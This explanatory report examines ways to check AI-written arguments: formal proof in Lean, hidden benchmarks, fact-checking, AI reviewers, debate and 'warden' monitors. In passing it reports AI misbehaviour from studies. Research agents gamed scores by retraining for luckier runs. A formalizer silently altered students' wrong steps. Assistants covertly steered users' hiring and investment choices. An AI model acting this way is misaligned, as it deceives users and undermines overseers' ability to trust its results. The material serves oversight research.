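On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could produce independent papers, and moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. AI has removed that limit. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

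| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was a record. It was 4% higher than September's, or 1% higher per day, because October is a day longer. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by almost 3% a month on average. They clearly didn't drop after the cap. The cap may have slowed their growth a little, but one month of data isn't enough to tell, since submissions also vary with conference deadlines and the academic year.

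One reason may be that the cap counts only the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026), in a post drafted with Claude's help, pointed out that a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers in bulk, could do the same. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, however, may have to hold one back. Rejected papers also count toward the cap, so authors have a reason not to submit an unusual paper.

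Avasthi would rather have arXiv prioritize papers that include their data, code and a record of what AI tools did, and use software to check whether the statistics can be recomputed. These measures would address the most common defects that Lee and colleagues found, which were mismatches between a paper and its own records. They would do little for conceptual arguments, because those leave no such records.

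A cap limits how many papers an author can submit, not how persuasive they are. It could help readers indirectly by giving moderators more time for each paper, which would make their verdicts more reliable. But an author with one persuasive but wrong paper needs only one of the two slots. Authors who have to choose will presumably submit the papers they think most likely to be accepted, which will be the most convincing ones, whether or not they are sound.

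## Tests of ways to check an AI-written argument

Several methods can help a reader check whether a post's argument is right. The most reliable ones work for only a few kinds of post, and those that work on any post depend heavily on the judgement of a person or, often, a model.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes ignore the prose and rely on a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking, and Lean is the program that mathematicians use most. It rejects a proof with a single bad step, however convincing the argument sounds in words. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20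 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

Without such a check, a wrong argument can convince even specialists for a while. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five small unsolved problems from their own field. It nearly solved three, and on one of those it disproved their conjecture. Its proofs for the other two were wrong but "initially appeared plausible and even convincing", and they saw the deep flaws only after examining the proofs in detail. Most readers would probably have done worse, since Feldman and Karbasi had chosen the problems. Newer models can prove much harder theorems, but readers still can't tell whether a proof is correct from how convincing it sounds.

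People write convincing false proofs too. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture in the late 2000s about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s. After a quantum computer looks at the string T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. According to the conjecture, if this polynomial varies much from string to string, flipping some single bit changes its value noticeably on average. If so, an ordinary computer could read that bit, find the next one that matters, and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. It could then predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings without exponentially more looks.

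In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that turned out to be wrong. At the time, Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that the proof looked "very approachable and clear", though he hadn't studied it carefully yet.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

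Lean checks the proof of a theorem but not what people say about the theorem. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, wrote on X that the proof meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. A research post could overstate a theorem in the same way while linking to a valid proof.

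### Whether the theorem matches the claim

Someone also has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the author describes in words. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since Lean would reject any proof of a false statement.

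A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes an inequality that an AI system proved very quickly. Lean had rounded the exponent 3/2 down to 1, so the system had proved something easier than intended. The AI-written statement compiled and "looked" right, and Tao blamed himself for not reviewing it carefully enough. He expected that the error would have surfaced later in the project, because other proofs needed the inequality. Most research posts are not followed by work that would expose an error in this way.

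OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its models on 6 October 2026. By Xena's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of errors, and none of the three had Lean code.

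*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly translate mathematical statements into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for 87% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 58% as having the right meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real mistranslations. Newer models do much better. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, and most of its objections to the rest were mistaken.

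Translation can also hide the errors that a check is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts found that it changed the meaning of 1.7% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) and 18.8% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't fit. A Lean version containing the slip wouldn't compile, so the system silently corrected it, despite an instruction to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

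For the same reason, a correct Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow and found that they don't correspond. Someone who studies the written version may therefore be learning an argument that Lean didn't check.

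A correct proof can also be badly written. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, and she found many of its citations irrelevant. Lean had accepted the proof, but a reader judging by style would have preferred GPT-5's false proofs.

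Lean could in principle check the logic of the bee paragraph, but the translator would first have to decide whether "registers as bad" is one property or two. If it is two, Lean rejects the argument until somebody adds the premise that a bee which weighs heat against sugar also feels the heat as bad. If it is one, Lean accepts the argument, but the ambiguity is then in the premise about what the experiments show, which Lean can't check. A model whose goal is to get the code to compile could do so by treating the two properties as one, or by adding the missing premise without comment.

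For most readers, believing that a result is "verified in Lean" is also "basically an appeal to authority" (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). Lean is an unusually good authority because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. But this kind of check only works for mathematics and some claims about software.

### Objective measurement

A test with a numerical score also lets readers judge a result without relying on the author's explanation. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used benchmarks to decide whether AI research had worked. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel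 for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, and a separate program scored the resulting models on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and they didn't know that Chen and colleagues had kept back another benchmark.

On all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The score would still measure whether a model now deceived people less, even if an agent's theory of why it deceived them was completely wrong.

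Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so probably included some luck. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in two-thirds of those the agent retrained the same model to try for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three. A hidden benchmark helps because a lucky score on one test is unlikely to repeat on another.

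The study also shows how an accurate measurement can give too strong an impression. Chen and colleagues write in their opening summary that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on one of three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all of these methods passed. Chen and colleagues explain this in an appendix, which most readers won't reach, and add that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

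Benchmarks also miss problems that nobody has built a test for, including ones that appear only in more capable models or after days of work. They are only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use.

Few research posts come with a benchmark, but authors could sometimes provide one. If a post claims a better way to forecast elections, readers can test the method on elections held after the post appeared, which the author couldn't have fitted it to. This works for the parts of a post that predict something measurable. In the bee paragraph, the measurable part is how many bees will land on a feeder at a given temperature, and the author's claims about that may well be right.

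### Checking claim by claim

Most posts contain neither a theorem nor a benchmark, so a reader has to check claims by opening the sources, redoing the calculations or rerunning the code. Few readers do this for every claim. If a post's conclusion depends on 20 claims and one is false, a reader who checks five at random has a 25% chance of picking the false one, and still has to recognise that it is false. The table gives the chance of picking at least one false claim when more than one is false.

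| False claims among the 20 | Reader checks 5 | Reader checks 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% |

Random checks are therefore good at exposing careless posts, but they can easily miss a single false claim in an otherwise careful one. If the argument depends on that claim, its conclusion is unsupported.

Readers can find errors much more reliably together than alone. If ten people each check five of a post's 20 claims at random, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them checks the single false claim. But people tend to check what is easy, and if all ten open the same five links, they do no better than one reader. Commenters can help others look elsewhere by listing what they checked, even if it was all correct.

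A reader can also improve the odds of finding an error by checking the most important claims first. This can still miss errors in reasoning. The error in the bee paragraph is an unstated claim that wouldn't appear on a list of 20 claims, so readers have to write it down themselves before they can check it.

Models can do some of this work. One LessWrong user who wanted automatic fact-checking on the site tried a model on three posts known to contain factual mistakes. It found and corrected the mistake in two of them, and added some useful but wordy context. Three posts are too few to estimate a success rate. Since all three contained mistakes, the test also couldn't show how often the model would flag a correct post, and false alarms are a common problem with such tools. Some tools also check very little. A link checker, for example, may confirm only that a web page exists, not that it supports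 the claim.

An AI fact-check can be a persuasive but wrong argument. *The future of fact checking is lies i guess* describes two long AI-written articles, with point-by-point explanations and many citations, that denied a federal agent had shot a Chicago pastor in the head with a pepper ball. Major news outlets had reported the shooting, and it was on video. The articles said their findings were based on the materials supplied for review, so each might have fairly summarized badly chosen sources. Anyone who asks a model to check a post against the post's own links risks the same mistake.

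Having AI correct errors may be riskier than having it find them. *How We Fact-Check AI-Written Content* reports that three models found 85 errors in 33 AI-written posts. AI agents then introduced new errors while fixing the old ones, and another 137 errors turned up. These are one blogger's own counts, but they suggest that a post needs another check after a model has corrected it.

When authors share their code, a model can check whether the text matches it. Mismatches between the two were the most common defect that Lee and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues had a second model compare each agent's description of its method with the code. The second model rejected the method if the two differed materially, or if the description left out a detail someone would need to repeat the work. A model could check a blog post that analyses a public dataset in the same way in a few minutes, if the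 author publishes the code.

Many people already ask models to check facts. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of fact-checking on the social network X, covers 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok and less likely to ask Perplexity. The check is less useful if people choose the checker they expect to agree with them.

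### AI reviewers

A fact-checker looks at one claim at a time, whereas an AI reviewer can read a whole text and object to its reasoning. But it is hard to know how far to trust the reviewer, since Greenblatt's AI reviewers sometimes approved work that had failed.

Zhang and colleagues compared AI reviewers with people on a narrower task, judging whether a Lean statement means the same as the original words. This resembles looking for equivocation, because the judge must notice when similar statements differ in meaning. They counted a translation as good only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations. People nearly always agreed when the AI judges accepted a translation, but they agreed with only four of the seven rejections of translations that compiled.

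The false alarms became more of a problem when the author was better than the reviewer. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that had compiled, all by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review, which used GPT-6.1 Sol and gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to Lean, classified only 4 of the 54 as real translation errors. So an author who revised the text to satisfy every objection would mostly have changed correct translations.

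A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss an error 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same errors, that figure is 30%, and the second reviewer raises confidence in the argument without catching anything new. For two AI models, the figure is probably between 9% and 30%, because they are trained on much of the same text.

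The two judges came from different companies, but Gemini accepted 99% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. That alone doesn't show that they miss the same mistakes, because most of those translations were right. In a more informative check, an expert reviewed 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Gemini rejected two of them and accepted 70, three of which were wrong, so it caught at most two of GPT-5.2's mistakes and missed three. The numbers are tiny, but they fit judges that tend to miss the same mistakes better than judges that each miss 30% of mistakes independently.

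An AI reviewer is most useful when it points to something the reader can check. For example, it might point out that "registers as bad" describes behaviour in one sentence of a paragraph about bees and a feeling in the next. The reader can look at both sentences and decide without trusting the reviewer. An objection that the post "overstates the evidence" gives the reader much less to check. The reader learns least when the reviewer raises no objection, because they would need to know how often it misses the kind of error in question.

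### Debate and text that is easier to check

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each debater is supposed to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to decide which argument is better. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

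Those questions had answers in the text, and debaters could quote the relevant passage. Later experiments on one-sided persuasion give mixed evidence about harder cases. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved people about as far when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them. If neither side has an advantage when people hear both, a debate would leave them roughly where they started. But the models in Jones and colleagues' chats gave up false positions far more often than true ones when participants pushed back. This suggests that direct challenge, which makes up much of a debate, favours the truth to some extent.

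A reader of a research post could ask one model to defend its argument and another to attack it. For the bee paragraph, the attacker would have a strong incentive to point out that the phrase has two meanings. The defender might reply that feeling is the best explanation of the bees' flexible behaviour, and the reader would then have to judge a real philosophical dispute. The debate wouldn't settle whether bees suffer, but it would show that the paragraph hasn't settled it either, which may be the most useful thing a debate can do for posts like this one.

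Developers can also train models to write arguments that are easier to check. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a larger model solved school mathematics problems and a smaller one judged the solutions. Training rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted. As training went on, people with little time also judged these solutions more accurately. But when the researchers trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that the smaller one would accept, people became worse at catching the errors. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the benefit depended on rewarding correct answers, which requires known answers.

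Rules can achieve part of this without any training. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to write a short paper describing each method and the reasons for it before they saw any results. They couldn't change the paper afterwards, so they couldn't invent a new explanation to fit the score. Before reading the studies, someone writing a post on insect sentience could similarly publish what evidence would persuade them that bees don't suffer.

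### A second model that warns the reader

A model can also warn people while they are reading or talking. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who made four decisions with an AI assistant's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of them, the assistant secretly tried to steer the person, for example towards the weaker candidate. Half of the conditions included a warden, a second model that read the conversation and could send the person private warnings. The warden couldn't block anything or see the assistant's hidden reasoning.

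The dishonest assistants succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was an older, weaker model than the assistant, which is encouraging for people whose checkers are all less capable than the models they need to check. In simulations where models also stood in for the people, wardens much weaker than the assistant still cut the assistant's success rate by an average of about 21 percentage points.

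The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, and with those assistants they made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than they did without a warden. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated sound advice about average returns as possible manipulation. If following a dishonest assistant and ignoring an honest one do equal harm, the warden is worth having only when more than about one assistant in five is dishonest, because it prevents 35 bad decisions per hundred dishonest assistants and causes 8.6 per hundred honest ones. A warden that gave warnings only when its confidence was fairly high might do better, though it would also catch less manipulation.

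For research posts, a warden might comment beside each paragraph. It would probably do best on posts written to order, where it could point out that every cited study favours one side. The study's warden looked for attempts to manipulate, but the bee paragraph's author may have made an honest mistake. The study's warden could also compare the assistant's advice with available facts, such as each fund's fees and chances of paying off. In the hiring task, where people had to weigh two candidates' strengths, it reduced the dishonest assistant's success by only 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance, and it often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates for steering. Judging an argument about animal minds is more like choosing between candidates than comparing fees.
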